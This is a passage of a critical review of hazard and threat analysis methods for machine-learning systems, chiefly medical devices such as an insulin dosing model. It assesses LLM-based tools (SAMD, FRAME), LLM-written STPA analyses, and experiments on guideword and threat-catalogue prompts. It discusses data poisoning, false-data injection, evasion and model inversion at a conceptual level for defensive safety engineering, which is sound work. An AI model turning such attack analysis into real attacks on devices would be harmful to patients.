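| Known flaws | 63.2% precision | 36 of the 57 flaws that SAMD selected | The researchers, who read the descriptions |
| Scenarios | 95.3% accuracy | The average of five device scores | Two language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |

To choose the model that writes the scenarios, the researchers compared GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 by hand on one scenario per device. GPT-4o had the highest share of correct steps, at 96.2%, compared with 94.4% for GPT-4 and 93.6% for Llama 3. With only five scenarios, one or two steps could account for a difference of this size. All three models are several generations old, so newer ones might write better scenarios.

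A scenario counted as correct only if both judging models approved every step. They checked whether each step was consistent with the system description and the flaw, and whether it was relevant to false data. Nobody tried the attacks on the devices, so this tested only whether the scenarios were plausible on paper.

The 95.3% figure also gives each device equal weight, although KIDScore D3 had one scenario and IDx-DR had 17. Four devices scored 100%, and IDx-DR scored 76.5% (13 of 17). Across all scenarios, the result is 32 of 36, or 88.9%.

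A manufacturer would probably get a lower figure, because the researchers removed the 21 wrongly selected flaws by hand before the language model wrote the scenarios. Without that check, SAMD would have produced 57 scenarios. If none of the extra 21 described a real way to inject false data, 32 of the 57 would be sound, or 56%.

The d-Nav results are another reason for caution. MedAIScout matched d-Nav with model inversion, which does not by itself change a dose. Hallajiyan and colleagues treat it as relevant because the attacker has to submit false inputs, but a scenario that ends with a patient receiving the wrong dose still needs to explain how the attack leads to that dose. The judges approved all four d-Nav scenarios, and a safety engineer would want to read them before relying on the score.

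SAMD saves time. Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that an analyst needs two minutes to judge a record and ten minutes to outline an attack. For IDx-DR, with 54 records and 22 selected flaws, that comes to about five and a half hours, whereas SAMD took about three minutes. An analyst who then checked the relevance of the 22 selected flaws would spend another 44 minutes, plus time to read the scenarios. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend a final human review, so the realistic saving is a few hours per device.

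### The claim to find "all possible ways"

Hallajiyan and colleagues write that SAMD detects "all possible ways" an adversary can exploit known flaws in connected devices to inject false data. Supporting this claim requires measuring recall, the share of real cases that the tool finds, and not just precision, the share of its outputs that are right. For example, the public documents for one device, KIDScore D3, mention two software libraries, SAMD selected one flaw, and the judges approved the one resulting scenario. The device's scores are all perfect, but they don't measure how many other routes an attacker might have.

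The researchers made one check for missed flaws. SAMD had rejected 108 of the 165 records it retrieved, and the researchers read a random sample of 22 of the rejected records. They found none that was relevant. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If five of the 108 had been relevant, a random sample of 22 would have missed all five about three times in ten.

The check also covers only records that the search had already retrieved, and several kinds of scenario drop out before or outside that search:

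- **Older flaws.** The search keeps the ten newest records for each technology, so 35 of the 36 confirmed flaws date from 2025. A hospital computer that nobody has updated for years may have an older flaw that no longer makes the list.
- **Undocumented technologies.** Manufacturers keep many details confidential. Hallajiyan and colleagues reply that a manufacturer can give SAMD fuller documents, which is true of its own product but less so of a glucose meter made by another company.
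- **Missing or late data.** SAMD rejects flaws that only stop a service, so a reading that never arrives falls outside the analysis, although it is the first deviation a HAZOP team would consider.
- **Poisoning.** A team using SAMD for a dosing model would get no scenario about the training data.

The database also lacks flaws that nobody has reported yet. This does not contradict the claim, which covers only known flaws, but some of the same researchers call it crucial to anticipate new attacks by considering unknown vulnerabilities as well (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*). An analyst could ask what would happen if the link between meter and app were insecure, whether or not the database has a record for it. STPA already encourages such questions, but a team that waits for a matching record may stop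 asking them.

### FRAME and the catalogue as a starting point

SAMD starts from a diagram of the system and looks for places where false data could enter. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) instead starts from a fixed list of attacks on machine learning, including poisoning, and estimates how serious each would be for a particular system and attacker.

People who know the system fill in FRAME's questionnaire, which a language model rewords to suit that system. They do not need to know about attacks on machine learning. Their answers show how far the system meets the conditions for each attack, such as access to the training data, and how much harm each kind of failure would do. FRAME also searches a dataset of attack success rates from published research for results on similar systems.

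The score for an attack runs from 0 to 10. Leaving aside the cap at 10, the calculation is:

score = 10 × I × [1 − (1 − F₁R₁)(1 − F₂R₂)]

Here I is the impact, F is the feasibility of the attack and R is its published success rate. The subscript 1 means a digital attack, such as altered data sent over a network, and 2 means a physical one, such as a sticker on a road sign. Suppose a digital attack on the dosing model has a feasibility of 0.5, a success rate of 0.8 and an impact of 0.9, and no physical version is feasible. The score is then 10 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 3.6.

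Feasibility is calculated by multiplying several conditions together, so an attack scores zero if the attacker cannot meet one of them. Poisoning would score zero for a thief with a patient's phone but could score highly for an engineer who maintains the training store. A team that assessed only the thief would see poisoning at the bottom of the list and might wrongly conclude that the system is safe from it.

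The success rates are also stated more precisely than the evidence supports. A language model extracted them from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers. FRAME loosens its matching criteria when there is no exact match, so the rate for a glucose model might come from quite different systems.

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six working systems, including an email security system and a model that ranks product reviews. Developers and researchers who worked with each system consistently agreed with the five attacks FRAME ranked highest. Three experts on attacks against machine learning discussed each case and gave FRAME an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy. Both groups saw the rankings before giving their opinions. Asking the experts for their own five attacks first would have been more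 informative, because people find it easier to approve a sensible list than to notice what it lacks. The experts also judged whether the results covered integrity, privacy and availability, but a list can cover all three and still omit an important attack.

FRAME then uses a language model to write a scenario for each of the five top-ranked attacks. These scenarios fit the application, but FRAME, unlike SAMD, does not trace a path through each connected device. Its advantage over SAMD is that it covers attacks on training. A team could use FRAME's ranking to choose which attacks to examine and then trace each one's path on the control structure.

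A tool that starts from a catalogue also misses any attack the catalogue omits. Kiribuchi and colleagues found five kinds of known attack that ATLAS did not list in 2025, including adversarial fine-tuning, which changes a trained model by training it further. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a proposal for analysing threats to applications that contain language models, uses the OWASP list and ATLAS, which then had 14 tactics and 58 techniques. ATLAS has grown considerably since, so a tool still using that version would be out of date.

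### Omissions in machine-written analyses

Research on STPA offers some direct evidence of how much language models leave out. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) asked models to list the sensors, controllers and actuators described in 100 patents, and compared the answers with a reference list. One query found 65.6% of the components on average. Combining the answers to four differently worded queries raised this to 92.1%.

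If each query had missed components independently, four queries would have found 98.6%. The lower result suggests that the models tend to miss some of the same components every time, so each further query helps less. An omission at this stage carries through to the unsafe control actions and the scenarios. Chen and Fleming also point out that a judge who reviews finished output cannot detect omissions. The same limitation applies to the two judging models in the SAMD evaluation.

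SAMD's first stage resembles this task, and its complete result on 30 technologies is consistent with the finding that merged searches miss less. Written scenarios are harder to check because no document lists all the correct ones.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, ran five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone landing system. Their software creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action, so a model cannot skip a type. Even so, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The software creates slots only for the controllers and actions that the model lists, so a model that lists few of them can fill every slot and still produce a short analysis.

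GPT-4o, which SAMD uses to write its scenarios, produced the fewest. The longer lists may contain repetition, and no safety engineers independently scored the analyses, so the counts do not show which model was best. But a manufacturer that used only one model would not know that another might have listed four times as many.

### Invented and irrelevant content

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for machine-written loss scenarios. GPT-4o wrote 50 scenarios for an aircraft braking system, and people familiar with STPA rated 49 of them correct and useful. For unsafe control actions, the figure was 39 of 50.

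The list of hazards in the prompt, however, included some from other systems, such as a satellite that cannot collect scientific data. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 concerned these unrelated hazards, and the raters marked all 22 correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend the ratings by correctly noting that a loss scenario need not involve a particular unsafe control action. But a failed satellite link is irrelevant to the design of an aircraft's brakes, and their own definition of an incorrect scenario includes one that does not pertain to the system. Counting those 22 as incorrect lowers the result to 27 of 50, or 54%. The unsafe control actions did not have this problem, probably because each had to refer to an action in the diagram.

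Besides losing time to irrelevant scenarios, a team can be misled by invented facts. Tetteh and colleagues warn that models cite safety standards that do not apply or do not exist. They wrote 21 rules for the model, including one that forbids inventing standards and requires the model to mark each reference for someone to verify. In a test with 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers, the rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Tetteh and colleagues wrote both the rules and the scoring scheme, so the improvement may be smaller under someone else's scoring scheme.

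A scenario can also contain no invented details and still leave out what makes it dangerous. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 car-industry hazard cases from a collection of 3,000. The cases follow the industry's method of hazard analysis, not STPA, and all involve unintended drive force. With examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. The best score for the chain of events that leads to the hazard was 0.20, and Wu and colleagues identify missing details of the driving situation as a major cause of error.

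This study also used a language model as judge, but under better conditions. The judge compared each answer with one that certified safety engineers had written, and Wu and colleagues found that its scores agreed closely with engineers' ratings on 180 outputs. Comparison with an expert's answer helps the judge detect omissions, but only those the expert did not also make.

SAMD could undergo a similar test. Mitra and colleagues have analysed FDA reports of recalls and adverse events, in one case covering 14 years of incidents with different models of the same device. Researchers could select the reports in which false data reached a device and count how many of the routes by which it did so appear in SAMD's scenarios. Most of the reports probably describe accidents, so the test would work best for flaws that an attacker could exploit in the same way.

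## Evidence that prompt lists help analysts find more

Engineers who propose prompts based on attacks expect them to widen an analysis, so that a team identifies hazards it would otherwise have missed. Their argument has four premises:

- Safety teams know little about attacks on machine learning.
- General prompts, such as "more" or "tampering", do not bring those attacks to mind.
- A prompt taken from a catalogue does bring them to mind.
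- The team would not have found the same scenario in some other way.

Suppose a pump engineer, two clinicians and a software developer study the insulin system, including its training store. None of them has heard of poisoning. The leader applies the guideword "other than" to the recorded doses, a clinician mentions typing errors, and the team moves on. If the leader then reads out a catalogue entry on poisoning, the developer may remember that an outside contractor can edit the store, and the team can add a scenario it had missed to the worksheet.

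The prompt adds nothing if any of the premises is false. The developer might already have known about poisoning, or might have thought of the contractor when the team discussed typing errors. The entry might have meant so little to the team that nobody connected it with the store. Even if the entry prompted the scenario, a routine review of access rights a week later might have revealed the contractor anyway. Only a comparison with a similar team that did not have the entry could rule this out.

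The first premise is plausible because Hallajiyan and colleagues observed that developers of medical machine learning often lack security expertise. But people without that expertise may still have read about particular attacks. A leader can easily check this by asking the team to write down every attack on machine learning they know before anyone sees a list.

An expert's opinion supports the claim about general prompts. Adam Shostack, who wrote a book on threat modelling, commented on Microsoft's guidance for machine learning in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog. The guidance covers perturbation attacks, also called evasion. In Microsoft's example, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image, which changes the model's prediction from normal to abnormal. Shostack would not generally expect a STRIDE-based analysis to reveal such attacks "without special training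 for the analysts".

The X-ray example also shows that a general prompt can still help. Shostack classes the change to the image as tampering, one of the six STRIDE words, and points out that the attacker would need write access to the clinical image store. A team using STRIDE could therefore decide to restrict access to the store, even if it did not realise how little noise can change the diagnosis.

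His remark is about STRIDE, not the HAZOP guidewords, and he did not test it. He also mentions training as an alternative to a prompt list, since it could give analysts the same knowledge. An hour spent explaining evasion and poisoning before the workshop might work as well as a list, and it would add no cells to the worksheet. An experiment that only compares a list with no help cannot rule this out.

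### Guidewords from a database of failures

Goromaru reports a small experiment on whether guidewords help people find risks that a brainstorm misses. The nine participants knew about security but were not safety specialists. Six identified risks by free association. The other three used guidewords for human factors, such as misjudgement, carelessness and ignorance, which came from a chart of causes in a Japanese database of failures. The participants studied a system that locates people or objects by Bluetooth and a control system with industrial robots. The experimenters then merged the two groups' lists for each system and counted the risks that only the guideword group had found.

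| System | Risks from free association | New risks from guidewords | Guidewords' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth location | 47 | 17 | 27% |
| Industrial robots | 81 | 27 | 25% |

The experiment resembles the proposals for machine learning in that its guidewords came from a collection of known causes and covered a subject outside the participants' own field. Security specialists readily think about intruders but may forget a tired operator, while a safety team is likely to overlook intruders. The result gives some support to the idea that a list can fill a gap in a team's knowledge.

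However, different people produced the two lists, so some of the gain may have come from having three more people. The six participants without guidewords found 47 risks in the Bluetooth system, or about eight each. Three more people adding new risks at that rate would have found about 23, and the same calculation gives about 40 for the robot system. The guidewords added fewer than that in both systems. Extra brainstormers would have repeated many earlier ideas and so added fewer new risks than these estimates, but measuring how many fewer would require another group of three without guidewords.

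The two groups also had different tasks, because the people with guidewords were looking specifically for human-factor risks. They might have found many of the same risks if someone had only told them to think about people's mistakes. Similarly, a list of twelve attacks would be unnecessary for the insulin system if a single instruction to consider how someone could deliberately mislead the model worked as well.

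The counts of 17 and 27 new risks also don't show how serious or plausible the risks were, or how many led to a change in either system.

### HAZOP words applied to software

A Polish research team ran two larger experiments with H4U ("HAZOP for Use Cases"). Using H4U, reviewers read the steps of each use case and look for events that would disrupt them, such as a customer paying with an expired credit card. The method combines the eleven standard HAZOP guidewords with three attributes: data going in or out, stored data, and time.

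The first experiment had 18 software engineering students. The second had 82 professionals with an average of six years' experience, and the researchers kept the results of the 64 who completed the task properly. Participants worked alone for an hour on a specification with 33 use cases and 156 steps, from which the researchers had removed all the events. Half of them used H4U, and the others searched for events however they liked.

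The researchers measured accuracy as the share of known events that a participant found in the steps they had reached. The known events were all the valid ones that anyone in either experiment had named. H4U users were significantly more accurate in both experiments, by about one standard deviation among students and half a standard deviation among professionals. Average accuracy was still low, ranging from 15% for professionals without the method to 26% for students with it. Perhaps because the students had recently studied use cases, they did better than the professionals.

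On average, reviewers using H4U took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long per step as those without prompts. The four groups' average accuracy lay between 15% and 26%, so the method could have raised accuracy by a factor of about 1.7 at most. So although H4U made reviewers more thorough at each step, those without prompts probably named at least as many events in the hour, spread over more steps.

Thoroughness may well be worth the time in a safety study, where a single missed hazard could kill someone. But the time could also go to a second person. If two unaided professionals each find 15% of the events and their omissions are independent, together they find 28%, slightly more than the best average for one person with H4U. In practice they would find less, because some events are obvious to everyone and their findings would overlap more. Even so, a study team should weigh prompts against other uses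 of the same hours, such as inviting a data scientist to the workshop.

The accuracy figures may understate the benefit of H4U. H4U users were slower, so fewer of them reached the later use cases, and the list of known events for those use cases came mainly from people working without the method. The researchers note that this could have raised the unaided groups' scores. The H4U users were also still learning the method, so their speed might improve with practice. More than half of those asked said they would like to use it in their next projects.

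The reviewers used the guidewords unevenly. "No" accounted for about 48% of the valid events found with H4U, and "as well as" for less than 1%. If a safety team also neglects "as well as", the standard list will rarely lead it to poisoning or model inversion. But the study is weak evidence that a team would do so, because the specification gave the reviewers little reason to look for contaminated data. "No" also came first on the list, and some reviewers treated "more" and "as well as" as equivalent.

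The researchers left out the events that matter most for attacks on machine learning. They did not count security events, which they treated as a separate subject. They also excluded anything the software could not detect, such as displaying the wrong form, because a use case describes how the software responds to an event. They rejected 1,593 of the 4,024 proposals as undetectable or invalid. A dosing model trained on false data does not detect its own error, so a reviewer who thought of that failure would have received no credit.

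### Threat catalogues in air traffic management

Labunets (2016), in *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, studied lists that are closer to catalogues of attacks. Her research was in air traffic management, where many engineers know a lot about safety but have never done a security assessment.

She and her colleagues first held discussions with 20 professionals from a European working group on air traffic security, in four groups of five. The participants had worked for 17.5 years on average, seven of them in risk assessment. The researchers asked them what makes a security method successful and recorded 248 mentions of success factors. Only five concerned catalogues, while 16 concerned clear steps in the process. Some participants did want a catalogue as a starting point to which people could add threats.

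Labunets concluded from these discussions that novices use catalogues to find threats they do not know, while experts start from their own knowledge and then use a catalogue to check for omissions and find the customary terms. The argument for widening the list assumes that a team will learn something new from it, so the argument concerns novices.

Two experiments in 2014 tested these ideas. The participants assessed a remotely operated control tower, from which air traffic controllers watch an airport through cameras and other sensors instead of a window. They had two days to identify threats and choose security controls to reduce the risk. One catalogue, from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, listed 32 threats in 155 pages. The other, a general catalogue from the German Federal Office for Information Security, listed 621 threats in about 2,500 pages.

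Independent industry experts rated the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). To score highly, threats had to be specific to the remote tower and significant for it. Labunets did not use the number of threats as the main measure because participants could copy any number of irrelevant ones from a catalogue.

#### Novices

In the first experiment, 18 master's students worked in pairs. They knew little about security regulation and almost nothing about air traffic. Five pairs used the air traffic catalogue and four used the general one.

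The choice of catalogue made little difference to the quality of the students' work. Pairs with the air traffic catalogue scored an average of 3.33 for threats and 3.27 for controls, while pairs with the general catalogue scored 3.08 and 3.58. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, although the students considered the air traffic catalogue more useful. The general catalogue had nearly twenty times as many threats, but the pairs who used it listed only slightly more, an average of 32 compared with about 30.

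A longer list of threats was not always a better one. One pair listed 53 threats and scored 3.33, while another listed 15 and scored 3.67. In a HAZOP, the longer list would have taken far more of the team's time.

Every pair had a catalogue, so the experiment compares two catalogues but doesn't show whether either was better than none. This is a limitation because the argument for widening depends on what people with little knowledge would find without a list.

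#### Professionals

In the second experiment, 15 professionals from Italian air traffic companies worked individually. Five used the air traffic catalogue, five the general one, and five had none. Labunets then compared three groups according to their knowledge of security. The table gives her quality scores, with average counts calculated from her record of each participant's results.

| Group | People | Average number of threats | Average quality of threats |
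|---|---|---|---|
| Security experts with a catalogue | 4 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Security experts without a catalogue | 5 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| Non-experts with a catalogue | 6 | 12.2 | 2.5 |

The experts with a catalogue listed more and better threats than those without one. The difference in quality was large and statistically significant for both threats and controls. This is the best evidence in these studies that a list of threats can improve an assessment, but it comes from people who already knew about security. They described the catalogue as a check for things they might have forgotten, and they could recognise which entries applied to the tower and ignore the rest.

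The result for non-experts is much less clear. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that non-experts with catalogues identified threats and controls of the same quality as experts without them. In the table, the non-experts scored slightly lower. Statistical tests could not show that the two groups differed or that they were equivalent, which is unsurprising with only six people in one group and five in the other. The researchers later called the comparison inconclusive.

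Even a clear tie would have been hard to interpret, because no group of non-experts worked without a catalogue. If such a group had scored 1.5, the catalogue would have helped a great deal, but if it had scored 2.5, the catalogue would have made no difference. Anyone who wants to give attack prompts to safety engineers who lack security knowledge needs a comparison of non-experts with and without a catalogue.

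The result for experts also depends on how participants are classified. The participant details in Labunets's appendix do not match the groups in her analysis. The published averages are correct only if the experts with a catalogue include two people whom the appendix lists as having no security knowledge. Two other participants appear in groups that contradict their entries. If the appendix is right, three experts with a catalogue averaged 4.0 for threats, compared with 2.9 for four experts without one. The gap is still large, but an exact two-sided rank test on groups of three and four cannot reach the usual 5% significance threshold, however far apart the scores are.

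The five people with the air traffic catalogue averaged 3.6 for the quality of their threats, while the five with the general catalogue averaged 2.7, about the same as the five with none. A catalogue might therefore need to fit the industry before it helps. But according to the published grouping, three of the four experts with a catalogue had the air traffic one, so the general catalogue may also have helped, and its users may have scored lower because most of them knew little about security. The groups are too small to tell which explanation is right.

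Participants' comments suggest that the general catalogue's length was part of the problem. One professional who had no catalogue watched people nearby get lost in its pages and return to the same two or three items. Others said it was hard to navigate and complained that it did not directly link each threat to suitable controls. The air traffic catalogue did include these links, and one of its users described finding the controls as mechanical work.

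Both assessors gave the most successful participant top marks for threats. One assessor explained that only this participant had included a threat relating to air traffic itself, the loss of safe separation between aircraft. The participant used the air traffic catalogue, but nobody recorded whether the idea came from the catalogue or from experience. For the insulin system, the equivalent would be to trace a poisoned record to a patient who receives too much insulin. A general list of attacks cannot do this for the team.

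### How much carries over to machine learning

None of these studies tested whether a catalogue of attacks on machine learning helps a safety team. They support parts of the argument for widening the guideword lists, but each involved other participants, lists or kinds of system.

The best-supported premise is that a listed item can bring something to mind. Experts in Labunets's study produced better threats with a catalogue, and Goromaru's participants named risks that had not come up in the brainstorm. Dürrwang's test, in which safety engineers used guidewords to identify assets and protection goals, also supports this. But the lists in these studies used fairly ordinary terms, such as "carelessness", which an engineer understands without training. One participant with the air traffic catalogue read only the threat titles and found them clear enough to work from.

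By contrast, a pump engineer can't tell from the term "model inversion" what to look for. Prompts from a machine learning catalogue may therefore help less than those in the experiments unless someone rewrites or explains them. The engineer should find "learned from false data" easier to use than "clean-label poisoning", but none of the experiments compared such wordings.

Less evidence supports the premise that the team would not have found the scenario otherwise. People with prompts did better than suitable control groups in both the H4U experiments and the comparison of experts with and without catalogues. However, the H4U control groups had no guidewords, whereas a team considering attack prompts already uses HAZOP or STPA. That team therefore already has some of the benefit that H4U's users gained from "no" and "late". A fair test would give both groups the standard method and only one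 group the attack entries.

Such a test would also need to study teams, because the H4U reviewers and the air traffic professionals worked alone and the students worked in pairs. In a HAZOP, people from several disciplines prompt each other, so the pump engineer's remark about a faulty meter may remind the developer of the training store. A list could therefore help a team less than it helps one person working alone. It could also help a team more, if one member understands an entry and can explain it to the rest.

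The experiments did not measure what safety engineers know about attacks on machine learning, or whether general prompts would remind them of any. The evidence for the first two premises is therefore still mainly the judgement of specialists such as Shostack.

Other experiments suggest that the material analysts work from affects which kinds of hazard they find, as well as how many. Labunets summarises a series in which Stålhane, Sindre and others gave people different descriptions of the same system. Each group found more threats in the part of the system its description showed. People using written use cases found more threats involving the system's functions and its users' behaviour, including more cases of the wrong patient receiving treatment, while people using diagrams of the messages inside the system found more threats in its internal workings.

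## Evidence that prompt lists narrow attention

If people find more threats in the parts of a system that a description shows them, they may find fewer in the parts it leaves out. A list of attacks could have a similar effect. Suppose the insulin team reads out twelve attacks and discovers that a contractor can edit the training store, but the discussion stays on attackers, so the pump engineer never brings up a hazard they would otherwise have mentioned, that the meter reads high in cold weather.

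A prompt list narrows attention if people using it find fewer problems outside the list than they would have found without it. An incomplete list does not necessarily have this effect. Okubo found that STRIDE alone did not cover the attacks reported at a security conference, but an analyst without STRIDE might have overlooked them too.

A prompt list could narrow attention in three ways. People may fail to notice what the list omits, its examples may pull their ideas in one direction, or they may concentrate on filling in the worksheet and stop thinking about the system. Psychologists have run experiments on omissions and examples, but these involved cars and coffee cups rather than hazard workshops. The evidence about worksheets is mainly practitioners' opinion.

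### Omissions from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and those into more detailed ones. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge such a diagram for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Some students saw this tree, and others saw one of two shorter versions, each missing three of the six main branches.

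The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays fell under each branch. The instructions warned them that the main branches probably did not cover every possibility.

Students with the full tree gave 19.5% of the delays to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose tree omitted the starting system, ignition and mischief should have given "all other problems" about 46.8%, the sum of these four figures, but they gave it 14%. The table shows the figures from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), including those for professional car mechanics.

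| Participants and tree | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share expected from the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branch | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

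Most of the missing share went to the branches that people could still see. Among students, for example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. With the same branches missing, they moved about 16 of the 38 percentage points that should have gone to "all other problems", whereas students moved about 6 of 39. Slovic and colleagues are therefore slightly harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. Experience may have helped, although the groups of mechanics were small and they still moved less than half of the points they should have.

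In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A safety team with a short list of causes could similarly underestimate a whole hazard. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split in two. How much a team thinks data poisoning matters might therefore depend partly on how many entries it has in the team's catalogue.

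### Why people neglect the missing branches

The researchers attributed this to availability, people's tendency to judge something as likely if examples of it come to mind easily, since a missing branch brings no examples to mind. Hirt and Castellan suggested in 1988 that people instead redefine the branches they can see. A student who finds no branch for the starting system might count a faulty starter motor under "battery", so the battery's larger share would not be a mistake. People might also assume that whoever drew the diagram included all the main causes, which would make a small share for "all other problems" reasonable.

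Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. To study trust in the diagram, they varied the credibility of the story that came with it. They also observed separately which causes people thought of and how they sorted causes into branches. Availability was a broad problem for estimates of likelihood, and ambiguous branches added to it. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the underestimate to credibility.

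For a workshop, the availability result is the worrying one, because a hazard that nobody thinks of is never recorded, whereas somebody can still act on a misfiled entry, such as mislabelled glucose records listed under "poisoned". The negative result for credibility may not fully carry over to workshops, because a catalogue from a government institute may have more authority than a cover story in a laboratory.

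The experiments still differ from hazard analysis. Participants in the original study divided up a percentage and did not have to name any causes. A mechanic who gave "all other problems" 21.5% might have listed a dozen if asked. The results apply more directly when a HAZOP team is estimating how likely each cause is than when it is still looking for causes.

What a catalogue includes can also affect these estimates. Slovic and colleagues report that people judged homicide and stroke to be about equally common causes of death, although stroke killed about 11 times as many people. Two American newspapers printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, but disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates closely followed the newspaper coverage. Slovic and colleagues point out that the influence could run in either direction, since newspapers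 may write about what already worries their readers.

Like newspaper crime pages, an attack catalogue describes deliberate harm in detail and contains little about ordinary mistakes. A team that has spent an hour discussing data poisoning may rate it as more likely than clinic staff typing the daily dose into the wrong box. That rating would be a poor basis for deciding which safeguard to build first.

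### Examples that attract similar ideas

In 1991 Jansson and Smith published experiments on this effect, which they named "design fixation". They asked student designers, each working alone, to produce ideas for a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. Some students also received a picture of an existing solution. The researchers deliberately chose pictures with flaws, including features that contradicted the instructions.

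Students who had seen a picture tended to repeat its main features, including its flaws. Some copied even when the researchers had told them to avoid particular features, which suggests they did not realise they were copying.

If catalogue entries work in the same way, a team that hears "an attacker changes each reading by a few per cent" may suggest changes to the patient's weight, the time stamp and the dose history. These are worth recording, but they all involve altered input data. None would prompt the team to consider a patient who skips lunch after the model has ordered a mealtime dose.

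Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. A group led by Purcell reported in 1993 that replications had largely failed, and that some apparent fixation was closely related to how familiar people were with existing designs. Most people know what a bicycle rack looks like, so they may draw a conventional one whether or not they have seen a picture. The designers also varied in experience and profession across the experiments.

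The same group later ran several experiments with Jansson and Smith's problems. *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* reviews them and reports that fixation appeared only when the example used principles from the designer's own expertise. In a workshop, this would mean that a pump engineer is unlikely to fixate on "clean-label poisoning", because the term gives the engineer nothing to build on, but a data scientist might. Labunets's security experts scored better with a catalogue, but they could still have fixated, because her assessors rated quality and a good but narrow set could have scored well.

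Fixation experiments also involve a different task from hazard analysis. A designer needs one good coffee cup, so copying a flawed one is a failure. A safety team, however, is looking for as many different causes as it can find. Repeating a listed attack is harmful only if the team then lists fewer causes of other kinds, which a count of copied features does not measure.

#### Warning people about the effect

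A workshop leader could tell the team not to let the examples limit its thinking, but experiments on such warnings have had mixed results. Luchins studied people who kept using a method they had learned when a simpler one was available, and found that the instruction "don't be blind" reduced the effect by about 55%. Jansson and Smith's instructions to avoid particular features made no such difference.

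*Following the wrong footsteps* (2005), by Chrysikou and Weisberg, reports a more favourable result with people who were not professional designers. Of three groups totalling 89 participants, one worked without an example, another saw a flawed example with a description of its flaws, and the third saw the same example with an instruction to avoid those flaws. The instruction removed the fixation effect.

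However, the participants in that third group knew exactly what to avoid. A workshop leader can't name the hazards that the team is overlooking, and can only give a general instruction, such as "think about causes other than attacks". That resembles Luchins's instruction more than Chrysikou and Weisberg's. Giving it takes a few seconds, so it is worth doing, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

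### Filling in the worksheet

Goromaru describes guidewords as hints that deliberately restrict what people think about, whereas in a brainstorm they can say anything. The purpose of the restriction is to direct people to places they seldom consider unprompted, such as the connections between components. Any guideword therefore works partly by narrowing attention, and the practical question is whether the team ever considers anything outside the list.

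Goromaru worries mainly about the demand for completeness. Analysts sometimes have to convince managers or customers that they have considered everything. The obvious way is to divide the system into parts, pair every part with every guideword and fill in every resulting cell. Goromaru argues that this kind of completeness has limits, citing the fault-tree experiments. A worksheet can have an entry in every cell and still omit a whole branch of causes because nobody included a cell for it.

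He warns against spending too long on filling every cell and against stopping after one entry. In both cases, analysts treat the worksheet as the goal. An attack prompt probably makes them more likely to stop after one entry, because the prompt nearly supplies that entry. For "poisoned" at the training store, an analyst can write "An attacker poisons the data" with little thought.

Goromaru gives no measurements of either habit, so his criticism is an informed opinion. A team could check its own worksheet by counting the causes in each cell. Haugen and Rausand list nine causes of "no flow", so a single deviation can have many. If nearly every cell contains exactly one cause, the team probably stopped early. Two or three causes in some cells, none in others and nine in a few would look more like the result of discussion.

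He also makes an opposing criticism, that guidewords are abstract and people new to them may look at "other than" and think of nothing. Concrete prompts would help these people, but would also give them examples to copy. Anyone writing prompts for a team without a machine learning specialist faces this dilemma, and rewording alone is unlikely to remove it.

### A wargame with surveillance drones

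A catalogue narrows attention more seriously if it omits much of what a real attacker would try. Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute provide some evidence on this in their March 2026 slides. They ran an exercise in which one team defended a system and another planned attacks on it.

The system was a swarm of drones that guarded the perimeter of a military base. A single operator gave instructions to an AI agent, which directed the drones, and a computer vision model searched the drones' sensor data for intruders. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose safeguards. The attackers used a modified version of STPA-Sec and had incomplete knowledge of the design. They worked out five tasks that any such system must do, such as planning a mission, avoiding obstacles and recognising events to report, and the real design included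 all five.

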